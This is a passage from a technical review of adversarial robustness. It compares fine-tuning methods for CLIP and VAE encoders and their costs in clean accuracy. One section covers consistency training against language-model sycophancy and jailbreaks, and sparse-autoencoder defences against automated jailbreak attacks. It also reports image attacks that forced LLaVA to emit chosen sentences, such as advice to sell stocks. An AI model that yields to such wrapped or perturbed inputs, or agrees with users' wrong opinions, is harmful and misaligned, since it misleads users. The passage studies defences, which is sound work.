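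CLIP can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Many vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, also use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect it to a language model without changing its weights, so an attacker who downloads CLIP also has the image encoder of both systems.

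### FARE and TeCoA

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune the image encoder with a method called FARE. For each training image x, it minimises

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f₀ is the original encoder. Ten steps of PGD search for the worst δ. The target f₀(x) comes from the original encoder, so training needs images but no labels or captions. Two passes through ImageNet are enough, and take about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

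The frozen target also prevents collapse, because an encoder that gave every picture the same output, or shrank all its outputs, would be far from f₀(x) on most pictures. FARE works as a consistency penalty even though no term compares f(x + δ) with f(x). If the worst distance at x is r, then f(x + δ) and f(x) are both within r of f₀(x), so they are at most 2r apart.

Keeping f(x) close to f₀(x) also preserves zero-shot classification. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any caption changes by at most 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖/‖f₀(x)‖. If an image's embedding moves by a tenth of its original length, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.2.

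TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses labels. It assigns a caption to each ImageNet class and trains the image encoder to keep each image most similar to its own class's caption, even under the worst-case perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that this loss ignores captions for classes outside ImageNet, so training can distort the embedding space around them. The loss also ignores the length of the encoder's output vectors, but LLaVA's language model receives those vectors without normalization.

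The comparison of both methods used ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. The attack ran the first two parts of AutoAttack for 100 steps each. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

| Encoder, training radius | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet at 4/255 (%) | Other datasets, clean (%) | Others at 2/255 (%) | Others at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
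| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training radius. TeCoA is much better on ImageNet, as expected, since it trains on ImageNet's labels. Under attack on the other datasets, neither method is consistently better. After training at 2/255, FARE is about level with TeCoA at that radius but trails by 6.5 points at 4/255. After training at 4/255, FARE leads by 3.6 points at 2/255 and by half a point at 4/255. The half-point lead comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images in two classes, where an encoder that puts every image in the same class scores about 50% under any attack. FARE scores 50.2% on PCAM and TeCoA 44.0%. Without PCAM, the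 averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

FARE's advantage is clearer in LLaVA, where Schlarmann and colleagues changed only the encoder. They scored LLaVA's descriptions of photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Attacks of size 4/255 lowered the score from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder, from 88.3 to 35.3 with TeCoA and from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE. They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each sentence. This worked every time with the original encoder, even at 2/255, but never with the TeCoA or FARE encoder trained at 4/255, although the attack ran for 10,000 steps.

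These experiments also show how much a test with old perturbations can overstate robustness. The FARE version of LLaVA scored 105.3 on pictures perturbed to fool LLaVA with the original encoder, about the same as on clean pictures. It scored 40.9 on pictures perturbed to fool the FARE version itself. The published tests of SRL-VAE almost certainly used old perturbations, so they could have missed a drop of this size.

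### LORE and the drift of clean outputs

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) reports that FARE is unstable early in fine-tuning. Clean accuracy drops sharply, especially at large radii such as 8/255 and 10/255, and the encoder may settle in a poor solution, losing much of what it learned in pretraining.

The objective suggests why. At the start of training, f equals f₀, so the clean distance ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ is zero and the worst-case distance is large. The maximum depends only on the worst perturbation, so moving the clean output adds no penalty until it is as far from the target as the perturbed output.

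An obvious remedy is to add the clean distance to the loss with a fixed weight. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried this and found that each gain in robustness still cost a lot of clean accuracy. LORE sets a limit on the clean distance instead:

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖f₀(x)‖² for almost every x.

Training enforces the limit with a weight λ(x) that differs between images and changes over time. A small network computes λ(x) from f₀(x). Training on each batch goes as follows.

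1. Use PGD to find the perturbation δ that moves each output furthest from f₀(x).
2. Update the encoder K times to reduce ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² + λ(x)(‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − ρ‖f₀(x)‖²).
3. Update the small network once, to raise λ(x) where the clean output is beyond the limit and lower it where the output is within the limit.

In Khodabandeh and colleagues' plots, the clean distance settles below the limit ρ during training. The limit may still not hold for every image, because the method solves the constrained problem only approximately and only on training images. Even if it did, individual predictions could change. They prove that the similarity between an image and any caption would then change by at most 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1, a value from one of their experiments. A tighter calculation gives about half that, but the similarity scores of competing captions usually differ by far less,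 so the retained accuracy is an empirical result.

Their main comparison uses a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, with the same 13 datasets and two attacks as the FARE experiments. The table gives averages over these datasets.

| Training radius | FARE, clean (%) | LORE, clean (%) | FARE at 1/255 (%) | LORE at 1/255 (%) | FARE at 4/255 (%) | LORE at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 38.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
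| 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The original encoder has 64.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% under each attack. LORE is better than FARE in every column, and its advantage in clean accuracy grows with the training radius, which fits the diagnosis. That advantage is even larger on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. After training at 8/255, the base-size DINOv2 encoder had 69.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet with FARE and 80.5% with LORE. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 16.0% with FARE and 21.8% with LORE. On a smaller DINOv2 encoder trained at 4/255, LORE gained 8 points of clean accuracy but was no more robust than FARE at 2/255 or 4/255.

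Some of LORE's improvement over FARE may come from extra training. Both methods made the same number of passes through the data, but LORE updates the encoder K times per batch, so it takes more steps than an ordinary FARE run when K is above 1.

### Penalties compared with training guided by text

Three papers from 2026 compare FARE with methods that also train on text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, argue that a single caption such as "a photo of a dog" is too narrow a target for an attack. On six animal classes, perturbations that always reduced an image's similarity to this caption reduced its similarity to richer descriptions only 65% of the time. Their method, SAFT, uses a language model to describe what each class looks like and keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name. It then trains on perturbations that reduce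 the image's average similarity to all five. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) had already proposed using better text to guide adversarial fine-tuning.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, blame the training data and the loss. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains CLIP further on perturbed versions of a million captioned pictures from the web. As in CLIP's pretraining, each picture has to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch.

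In the third paper, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat the two approaches as complementary. They argue that text-guided training works best on classes covered in training, while FARE's robustness carries over better to new ones. Their method, CARE, trains one copy of the encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's. An extra term keeps the two copies' outputs on clean inputs aligned, and the final encoder uses a running average of their weights.

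All three papers report results for ViT-B/32. In the lower rows of the table, the number before the slash is average clean accuracy on datasets not used in training, and the number after it is average accuracy under attack.

| | SAFT | AdvFLYP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE's training images | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Radius, training and test | 1/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 |
| PGD steps in training | 2 | 2 | 10 |
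| Attack in the test | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
| FARE (%) | 58.7 / 17.9 | 59.5 / 21.0 | 47.6 / 23.5 |
| TeCoA (%) | 43.1 / 26.0 | 51.4 / 32.2 | 40.7 / 23.0 |
| The paper's own method (%) | 55.3 / 35.4 | 55.8 / 37.7 | 49.1 / 25.6 |

In the SAFT and AdvFLYP experiments, FARE has the best clean accuracy but trails each paper's new method by about 17 points under attack. A SAFT variant whose descriptions come from a model that is also given example images leads FARE by 16 points. In the CARE experiments, FARE is about as robust on new datasets as TeCoA and two of its extensions, which score between 23.0% and 24.0%. It trails only on ImageNet, with 19.1% against 28.6% for TeCoA.

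SAFT's robustness needs a further check. Its loss builds on that of TGA-ZSR, which extends TeCoA by using text to guide the encoder's attention to parts of the picture. Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% accuracy for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, but when Xing and colleagues retrained it, it reached 38% under PGD and only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained it and got 23.3% at the larger radius of 4/255, so the failure may be specific to one training run. Zhang and colleagues report 30.1% for SAFT under AutoAttack. That comparison leaves out FARE, so the gap of 16 to 17 points between SAFT and FARE was measured only under PGD.

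### Why the results for FARE differ

Khodabandeh et al. and Xing et al. both trained FARE on ImageNet at 1/255, starting from the same CLIP encoder, and their tests share ten datasets. The following averages use their published figures for these ten datasets.

| Encoder | Experiments | Clean (%) | Attacked at 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | LORE | 65.8 | 0.0 |
| FARE | LORE | 61.8 | 38.1 |
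| LORE | LORE | 62.5 | 41.2 |
| Original CLIP | AdvFLYP | 62.8 | 0.1 |
| FARE | AdvFLYP | 60.3 | 22.1 |
| TeCoA | AdvFLYP | 52.5 | 33.6 |
| AdvFLYP | AdvFLYP | 56.7 | 39.2 |

FARE's accuracy under attack differs by 16 points between the two sets of experiments, about as much as the gap between FARE and the text-guided methods. On CIFAR-10 alone, it is 61% in one set and 20% in the other. Differences in the attack are unlikely to explain this, because the FARE encoder tested by Xing and colleagues did barely better under ten-step PGD than under the complete AutoAttack. Details of the test, such as the wording of captions, may explain the 3-point difference for the original CLIP on clean images, but probably not the 16-point difference for FARE.

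The short search during training is a more likely cause. When fine-tuning starts, the distance that FARE's attack has to increase is zero at δ = 0, and so is its gradient, so the search has to start from random noise and its first step can only improve on a random direction. TeCoA's classification loss usually has a useful gradient from the start, so two steps may be enough for TeCoA but too few for FARE. In the CARE experiments, which used ten steps, FARE did as well as TeCoA on new datasets. That fits this explanation, but those experiments also used a larger radius. Retraining FARE at 1/255 with two and with ten steps would show whether the number of steps is the cause.

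So the gap of 16 to 17 points is weak evidence that training a robust encoder requires text. In the table above, LORE does at least as well as AdvFLYP on both measures without captions. A comparison across papers is too rough to rank the two, but it suggests that penalty-only training can be competitive at this radius.

Xing and colleagues also tested a consistency penalty within their own method. It adds two distances between normalised outputs:

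‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x + δ)‖.

The penalty raised average clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% but left accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged at 35%. One reason may be the last term, which pulls the new encoder towards the original encoder's output for the perturbed picture. At the start of fine-tuning, this target is the output that the attack has displaced. FARE instead uses the original encoder's output for the clean picture as its target. A different penalty, on changes in the similarities between pictures and captions, raised accuracy under attack to 37.4% but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

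### The cost in clean accuracy

The drop in clean accuracy varies widely between tasks. With FARE trained at 4/255 on the large encoder, clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday animals and vehicles. On flower species it fell from 79.2% to 58.1%. On EuroSAT, which contains satellite pictures of ten types of land, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, and training at 2/255 gave only 25.4%. Tasks that depend on fine detail, or on pictures unlike those in the fine-tuning set, seem to lose the most accuracy.

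Anyone planning to use a robust encoder should therefore test it on their own task. The robust encoders also made LLaVA's answers less accurate. On a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, was 84.5 with the original encoder, 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255 and 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255. TeCoA lowered the score further at both radii, to 75.9 and 72.2.

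Larger encoders may lose less clean accuracy. At 4/255, FARE lowered average clean accuracy over the 13 datasets by 12 points for the large encoder and 19 for the small one, though different groups trained the two encoders.

Lei and colleagues use several encoders to try to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. They cite an earlier fine-tuning method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own system combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on the user's clean data, and relies more on whichever is more confident. On CIFAR-10, with encoders pretrained on the same dataset, average clean accuracy was 93.6%, against 93.3% for the baseline. Because the system needs three encoders, this result does not show that a single encoder can become robust without losing clean accuracy. In this test,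 the attacker knew the public encoder but not the user's own.

### Captions with changed characters

CLIP's text encoder is also unstable. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tune it with a version of FARE's objective:

max ‖f(S′) − f₀(S)‖² over all S′ within k edits of S.

S is a caption, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Since FARE barely changes the image encoder's outputs on clean images, the image and text encoders could be fine-tuned separately and still used together.

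Text is discrete, so no perturbation is smaller than one edit, and a Lipschitz bound in pixel distance has no direct counterpart. One could define a constant per edit, but a very small one would be undesirable because a useful encoder has to represent "cat" and "car" differently, although they differ by one letter. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a caption of 100 characters has only about 20,000 neighbours at one edit. Checking each of them would prove robustness to single edits for that caption without any Lipschitz constant, but at two edits there are hundreds of millions to check.

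PGD does not work on characters, so training uses a search called LEAF. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position that moves the representation furthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and again keeps the one that moves the representation furthest. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions. A more thorough search took 118 seconds and gave almost the same robustness after training on a small CLIP model, 60.2% compared with 59.8% for LEAF.

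On AG-News, a set of news texts in four topics, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3% under the worst edit a strong attack could find. Training with a single random edit achieved about half of this gain. Random neighbours also gave only part of the gain in Cemgil and colleagues' small autoencoders. The encoder trained with one edit remained more robust than the original in tests with up to five edits.

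The choice of allowed text edits affected accuracy on images. When training allowed every edit, CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, even though the image encoder had not changed. The text encoder had learned to give similar representations to captions with different meanings, which zero-shot classification needs to tell apart. Editing a single character can change a caption's meaning, whereas changes to an image carry this risk only at large radii. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then excluded edits that create new English words, which kept most of the accuracy on images with a similar gain in robustness on text.

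### Prompts with irrelevant cues

In language models, the input changes that matter are often much longer than a typo. In sycophancy, the model agrees with a wrong opinion that the user mentioned before asking a question. In a jailbreak, a user wraps a harmful request in text that gets the model to answer it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures to respond consistently to a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it.

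Their activation consistency training works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next for every token, or piece of text. It minimises the average over layers and tokens of

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. This is FARE's frozen target again, but the altered input comes from a prepared set of wrappings, with no search for the worst one. The two prompts also have different lengths. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically, so the loss covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the user states an opinion and then asks a question, this shared part is the question. Its activations still depend on the opinion, because the model has already processed it.

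To find out how much this could achieve, the team at Google DeepMind copied the clean prompt's activations into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, avoided sycophantic answers 49% of the time without this intervention and 86% with it. Training raised the rate from 49% to 64%, which was about 40% of the possible gain.

An alternative to training on activations is to train on outputs, so that the model gives the same answer to the wrapped prompt as to the clean one. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but output training was far more effective against jailbreaks. For the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation training and 5.7% after output training. Output training also made the model more reluctant to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 75.5% of them, compared with 88.3%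 after activation training, though this difference is uncertain because the tests contained only 191 of these requests.

Training on outputs to reduce sycophancy even increased the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts. A model can behave consistently without having similar representations if its later layers remove the difference. This limits how much a distance penalty can help when only the final answer matters. The distance matters more for a published encoder, because users will attach new classifiers that may be sensitive to it.

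Irpan and colleagues used only examples where the model had responded well to the clean prompt, since the method would otherwise teach it to be consistently wrong. Their tests included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, but no attack that searched for weaknesses in the trained model.

A sparse autoencoder, mostly used to interpret language models, can rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, without further training of the model. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted one into one layer of each of six language models and ran automated jailbreak attacks. The median success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 55% to 19%, although the attacker could compute gradients through the autoencoder. Attacks developed on the unmodified model succeeded less often when the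 autoencoder was allowed fewer active features. This may be because the autoencoder discards information that the attacks use, but it can also discard information that the model needs. The robustness is empirical because inserting the autoencoder doesn't limit how fast activations can change.

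## What stability costs in reconstruction quality

An autoencoder has to reconstruct different images differently, which limits how stable it can be. This limit follows from the triangle inequality alone, but it explains little of the quality that stable autoencoders lose in practice.

### A lower bound on the error

Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant b and the decoder has constant a. The reconstructions of two inputs u and v are then at most ab‖u − v‖ apart. If each reconstruction lies within a distance e of its own input, going from u to v by way of the two reconstructions gives

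‖u − v‖ ≤ e + ab‖u − v‖ + e,

and therefore

e ≥ ½(1 − ab)‖u − v‖.

For example, two digits that differ completely in 100 pixels are √100 = 10 apart. With ab = 0.5, their reconstructions are at most 5 apart, so the two errors add up to at least 5, and at least one is 2.5 or more. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, an error of 2.5 is 0.09 of the brightness range at every pixel. Training cannot lower this bound, and it also holds for a VAE with a fixed σ, since adding the same noise to both representations does not change the distance between them.

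Once ab reaches 1, the right side is zero or negative and the bound rules nothing out. With a = b = 5, the Lipschitz-VAEs of Barrett and colleagues have a product of 25, or 6.25 with the correct constant of ¼ for the decoder's final sigmoid. Even with that correction, the bound would rule something out only if the constant chosen for both networks were below 2. But reconstructions were already too poor for practical use when that constant was below about 5, so something else must cause most of the loss in quality.

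Stability and accuracy are compatible in principle, even when the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder multiply to exactly 1. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) projects images onto the flat subspace that preserves most of their variance, and its encoder and decoder both have constant 1. If the images lie exactly in that subspace, PCA reconstructs them perfectly and removes any perturbation at right angles to it.

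Curved data can require a larger product ab. Suppose the data lie on a half circle of radius R and the representation is a single number. The ends of the half circle are 2R apart in a straight line, so their representations are at most 2Rb apart. As the representation moves between them, the decoder's output has to trace the whole half circle, which has length πR. So πR ≤ 2Rab, and ab must be at least π/2, about 1.57. A second latent dimension would remove this requirement, because the encoder could copy both coordinates. Curvature could explain some of the loss in reconstruction quality at a = b = 5, but only if the digits lie on a surface that winds a great deal.

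### Latent noise and the prior

Latent noise and the prior are more likely causes. Barrett and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two, so this is an inference from two simple calculations.

For the noise, take a single feature of the image with variance V. The encoder multiplies it by b and adds noise of standard deviation σ, and the decoder multiplies the result by whatever factor works best. The average squared error is then

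V / (1 + b²V/σ²).

With b = 5 and σ = 0.5, a feature with variance 1 loses 1% of its variance. A fine detail with variance 0.01 (a typical variation of 0.1) loses half. An encoder free to multiply this detail by 50 would lose only 1% of it. Nothing special happens at ab = 1, and the decoder's limit has no effect, because the best decoding factor at b = 5 is 0.2 or less for both features. The encoder could also preserve the detail by lowering σ to 0.05, but this adds about log 10, or 2.3, to the KL term for that dimension.

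The prior matters because a decoder with a Lipschitz constraint can produce very different images only from representations that are far enough apart. To raise a pixel from 0.1 to 0.9, the input to the final sigmoid has to rise by 4.4. If two digits differ in this way in 100 pixels, their inputs to the sigmoid are √100 × 4.4 = 44 apart. If the decoder's Lipschitz constant before the sigmoid is 5, it can produce both digits only if their representations are at least 8.8 apart. Two random draws from a standard normal prior in 10 dimensions are typically about 4.5 apart. The encoder can place the representations outside the prior's usual range, which adds about 9.7 to the KL term for each if they lie on opposite sides of the centre. If it keeps them closer together, the decoder's images will be greyer.

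At a constant of 10, the required distance falls to 4.4, which fits easily within the prior. At a constant of 3, the distance rises to nearly 15 and the penalty to about 27 per image. These figures agree well with the useful range of about 5 to 10 that Barrett and colleagues found with this prior, and with the wide spread of their models' representations. If the explanation is right, a wider prior should make smaller constants usable.

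The way the layers are built may also reduce reconstruction quality. Once orthonormalisation has converged, the encoder mean in these models stretches ten directions by exactly its Lipschitz constant at every input and does not change along any others. Before the sigmoid, the decoder also stretches every latent direction by exactly its Lipschitz constant. It therefore cannot change slowly within one kind of digit and quickly between two kinds, as a standard decoder can.

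Better designs for constrained networks can recover some of the lost quality. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, train autoencoders with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Their hidden layers replace each number with its cosine and sine, which together preserve small distances. At every representation size they tried, pixel error was lower than with four earlier kinds of constrained layer and 12–24% lower than with PCA. Since the same limit applied to every method, the earlier layers lost some accuracy because of how they enforced it. However, the constant of 1 applies in a norm learned from data. If this norm weights some directions ten times as heavily as others, the Euclidean constant can be as high as 10, so the result does not carry over directly to attacks with a Euclidean radius.

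### What the quality scores measure

Studies of this cost use several scores, and a change to a model can improve one and worsen another.

Squared error compares a reconstruction with its original pixel by pixel, and PSNR is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. Both favour blurry reconstructions. Suppose that, given the representation, a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A decoder that picks one at random has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that always outputs grey (0.5) has an error of 0.25, even though the grey version looks worse.

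Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. LPIPS compares features from a trained image network, so it tends to detect missing texture that adds little to squared error.

Reconstruction FID compares the set of original images with the set of reconstructions, without matching each image to its own reconstruction. A model that turned every picture into a different but realistic one could therefore score well. The FID of generated samples compares real images with images the decoder makes from random draws from the prior. The encoder isn't used, so the score gives no direct information about reconstruction error.

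The log-likelihood of a reconstruction also depends on how confident the decoder's predictions are. Barrett and colleagues use the continuous Bernoulli distribution, a standard choice for pixels between 0 and 1. If a pixel is black and the decoder lowers its prediction from 0.01 to 0.001, the log-likelihood rises by 0.4. Over 100 such pixels the gain is 40, though nobody could see the difference. Limiting a decoder's slope makes such extreme predictions harder to reach, so some of the resulting loss in likelihood may not make the images look worse.

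### Costs in small VAEs

Barrett and colleagues compared Lipschitz-VAEs with different Lipschitz constants and found that the average log-likelihood of MNIST reconstructions fell as the average robustness margin grew. The constant controls both, so within this family of models the designer has to trade one for the other.

For the consistency penalties, Cemgil and colleagues report reconstruction error on test images and FID for the same ColorMNIST models that they attacked.

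| Model | Reconstruction error | FID | Digit accuracy under attack at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1369.2 | 12.44 | 0.0 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at 0.1 | 1372.5 | 13.01 | 1.8 |
| Smooth Encoder, trained at 0.2 | 1374.9 | 11.72 | 87.3 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 1371.9 | 15.46 | 54.8 |
| Hybrid, trained at 0.1 | 1373.3 | 13.90 | 24.5 |
| Hybrid, trained at 0.2 | 1374.3 | 13.89 | 79.8 |
| Self-supervised variant | 1379.3 | 12.44 | 20.8 |

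The unit of the published figures is unclear, so describing the rise from 1369.2 to 1374.9 as 0.4% means little. A plain mid-grey picture has a squared error of at most 0.25 per colour value, or 588 for a 28 × 28 colour image, so the published figures must use another scale or include a constant. The differences between models can still be compared with each other.

Every penalty raised the reconstruction error, but the increase was not proportional to the robustness gained. The Autoencoding VAE had a smaller increase than the Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1 (2.7 against 3.3) and is far more robust at radius 0.2. The models rank differently by FID, with the Smooth Encoder trained at 0.2 ahead of the plain VAE and the Autoencoding VAE last. It is hard to know how many of these differences are real without the spread over repeated training runs.

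The self-supervised variant has the largest increase in error, 10.1, but the same FID as the VAE. It keeps the VAE's decoder, so the FID of images generated from the prior cannot change. Its reconstructions get worse because the encoder's outputs no longer match those the decoder was trained on. In the other methods, the decoder trains alongside the encoder and can adapt to it.

On CelebA, reconstruction error was 7203.9 for the VAE, 7208.8 for the 5-step Smooth Encoder, 7276.6 for the Autoencoding VAE and 7347.3 for the self-supervised variant. The Autoencoding VAE's increase over the VAE was about 15 times the Smooth Encoder's. This fits the earlier result that the Autoencoding VAE's representations had lost much of the information about smiles, while the 5-step Smooth Encoder's had not. The Autoencoding VAE was also more robust than the Smooth Encoder on most attributes, so at least part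 of its additional error may result from making it more stable.

Error rose for the Autoencoding VAE in all of Cemgil and colleagues' experiments. They write that FID did too, but on CelebA it fell slightly, from 99.86 to 97.92. They suggest that reconstruction quality drops because the encoder is constrained more tightly than in a VAE. They leave open whether this drop is fundamental, and expect that better training could improve both networks.

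### A robust autoencoder with a different prior

The main evidence that stability doesn't have to reduce reconstruction quality comes from Saseendran and colleagues, whose robust autoencoder beat every VAE they compared it with on both quality and stability. It differs from a VAE in three relevant ways.

Its encoder is deterministic, so it maps each image to one representation z and outputs no σ. Training still adds standard normal noise to z before decoding.

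Its prior is a mixture of Gaussians, ten of them on MNIST, rather than a single Gaussian. The training loss compares a whole batch of representations with the prior, first one dimension at a time and then through the covariances between dimensions, and has no KL term for each image. An image can therefore lie far from the centre without penalty as long as the batch has the right distribution. By the calculation above, this should relieve much of the pressure that a VAE's prior puts on its decoder.

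Finally, the loss couples clean and attacked representations. A one-step gradient attack finds a perturbed version of each training image whose representation z′ is far from z. The loss then pushes the covariance between z and z′ towards κ times the covariance of the prior, where κ is the coupling strength. If training meets this target exactly and the two sets of representations have the same mean, then

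average ‖z − z′‖² = 2(1 − κ) × (total variance of the prior).

For two unrelated images, the same average is 2 × (total variance). At κ = 0.95, the value for MNIST, an attack therefore moves a representation about √0.05 ≈ 0.22 times the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated images. Shrinking all the representations doesn't help meet the target, because the target measures movement relative to their spread, which the prior fixes. But the target is an average over images and over the attacks found in training, so it doesn't limit the movement for the worst image or the worst attack.

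The next table gives the MNIST results for all seven models. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between latent dimensions. Clean similarity compares test images with their reconstructions. Its values come from the paper's supplement, *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary with Deterministic Autoencoders* (Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues, 2022). The last two columns use attacks with a Euclidean radius of 3. Lower similarity to the attacker's target is better in a latent-space attack, and higher similarity to the original reconstruction is better in a maximum-damage attack.

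| Model | Clean similarity | FID of generated samples | Similarity to target, latent-space attack | Similarity to original, maximum-damage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.94 | 43.21 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| β-VAE | 0.93 | 42.72 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.93 | 45.61 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Lipschitz-VAE | 0.85 | 59.45 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Smooth Encoder | 0.91 | 47.34 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 0.92 | 48.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
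| Saseendran and colleagues | 0.97 | 39.37 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The VAEs built for stability reconstruct clean digits less accurately than the plain VAE. The same holds on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, where the Lipschitz-VAE always has the lowest similarity. Cemgil and colleagues' results show an effect in the same direction, and the two groups implemented both penalties separately.

Some of the Lipschitz-VAE's poor FID probably comes from how the samples are drawn. Barrett and colleagues point out that its representations spread so widely that a random draw from the prior often lands where the decoder has had little training. This sampling problem does not explain the clean similarity of 0.85.

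The new model has the best value in every column. It also has the best FID on the other three datasets. On SVHN, for example, its FID is 38.89, compared with 58.98 for the VAE. Its lead in stability is sometimes small. On CelebA, the new model and the Smooth Encoder both score 0.97 under maximum-damage attacks of radius 1, and at radius 5 the new model scores 0.80 and the Smooth Encoder 0.76.

A comparison with VAEs cannot isolate the effect of stability on reconstruction quality, though, because the new model also has a different prior and kind of encoder. The fairer baseline is the same autoencoder without adversarial training. Saseendran and colleagues tested this baseline on MNIST, along with an intermediate version that trains on attacked images but does not couple them to the clean ones.

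| Version | FID of generated samples | Similarity to original, maximum-damage attack at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 38.89 | 0.37 |
| Attacked images, no coupling | 40.16 | 0.56 |
| Attacked images and coupling | 39.37 | 0.82 |

Against this baseline, stability improves greatly, and FID rises by 0.48 instead of falling by 3.84. The robust model's FID varies by about 0.9 between runs, so the rise could easily be chance. This is good evidence that coupling can leave generated images about as good as before.

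The effect on reconstructions is less certain. The supplement gives clean similarity for the robust version (0.97) but not for the version without adversarial training, which might score the same or higher. The FID of generated samples can't show the effect either, because computing it doesn't involve the encoder.

Much of the advantage over VAEs seems to come from the prior. With a single Gaussian as the prior and everything else unchanged, the robust model's FID on MNIST is 41.41 in one of the supplement's tables and 42.45 in another, not far below the VAE's 43.21. It falls to 40.11 with five Gaussians and 38.02 with 25. More Gaussians also improve stability, from 0.73 to 0.83 under maximum-damage attacks of radius 3. Saseendran and colleagues attribute this to clustering, which places similar images near each other and far from different ones. The results also support the view that a tight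 prior accounts for part of the quality that stable VAEs lose.

In the experiments on coupling strength, FID worsens noticeably only when κ reaches 1. As κ rises from 0.1 to 0.95, FID stays between 39.28 and 40.18, while similarity under a maximum-damage attack of radius 3 climbs from 0.59 to 0.82. Raising κ to 1 increases FID to 41.86 and improves similarity only to 0.83. Saseendran and colleagues accept that overly strong coupling must harm reconstructions. In the limiting case, where every input has exactly the same representation as all its neighbours, all inputs would share one representation, because a chain of small steps connects any two of them.

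The choice of attack in training made little difference to FID or similarity. Replacing the one-step attack with PGD changed FID from 39.37 to 39.10 and similarity from 0.82 to 0.83, but doubled the training time. Saseendran and colleagues tuned the new model's coupling strength for each dataset, which may have given it an advantage in the comparison of seven models.

### Clean images in Stable Diffusion's encoder

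Lee and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning even improves clean reconstructions. They tested SRL-VAE, their fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion's encoder, on 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 50,000 from ImageNet.

| Test images and encoder | PSNR | Structural similarity | LPIPS | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
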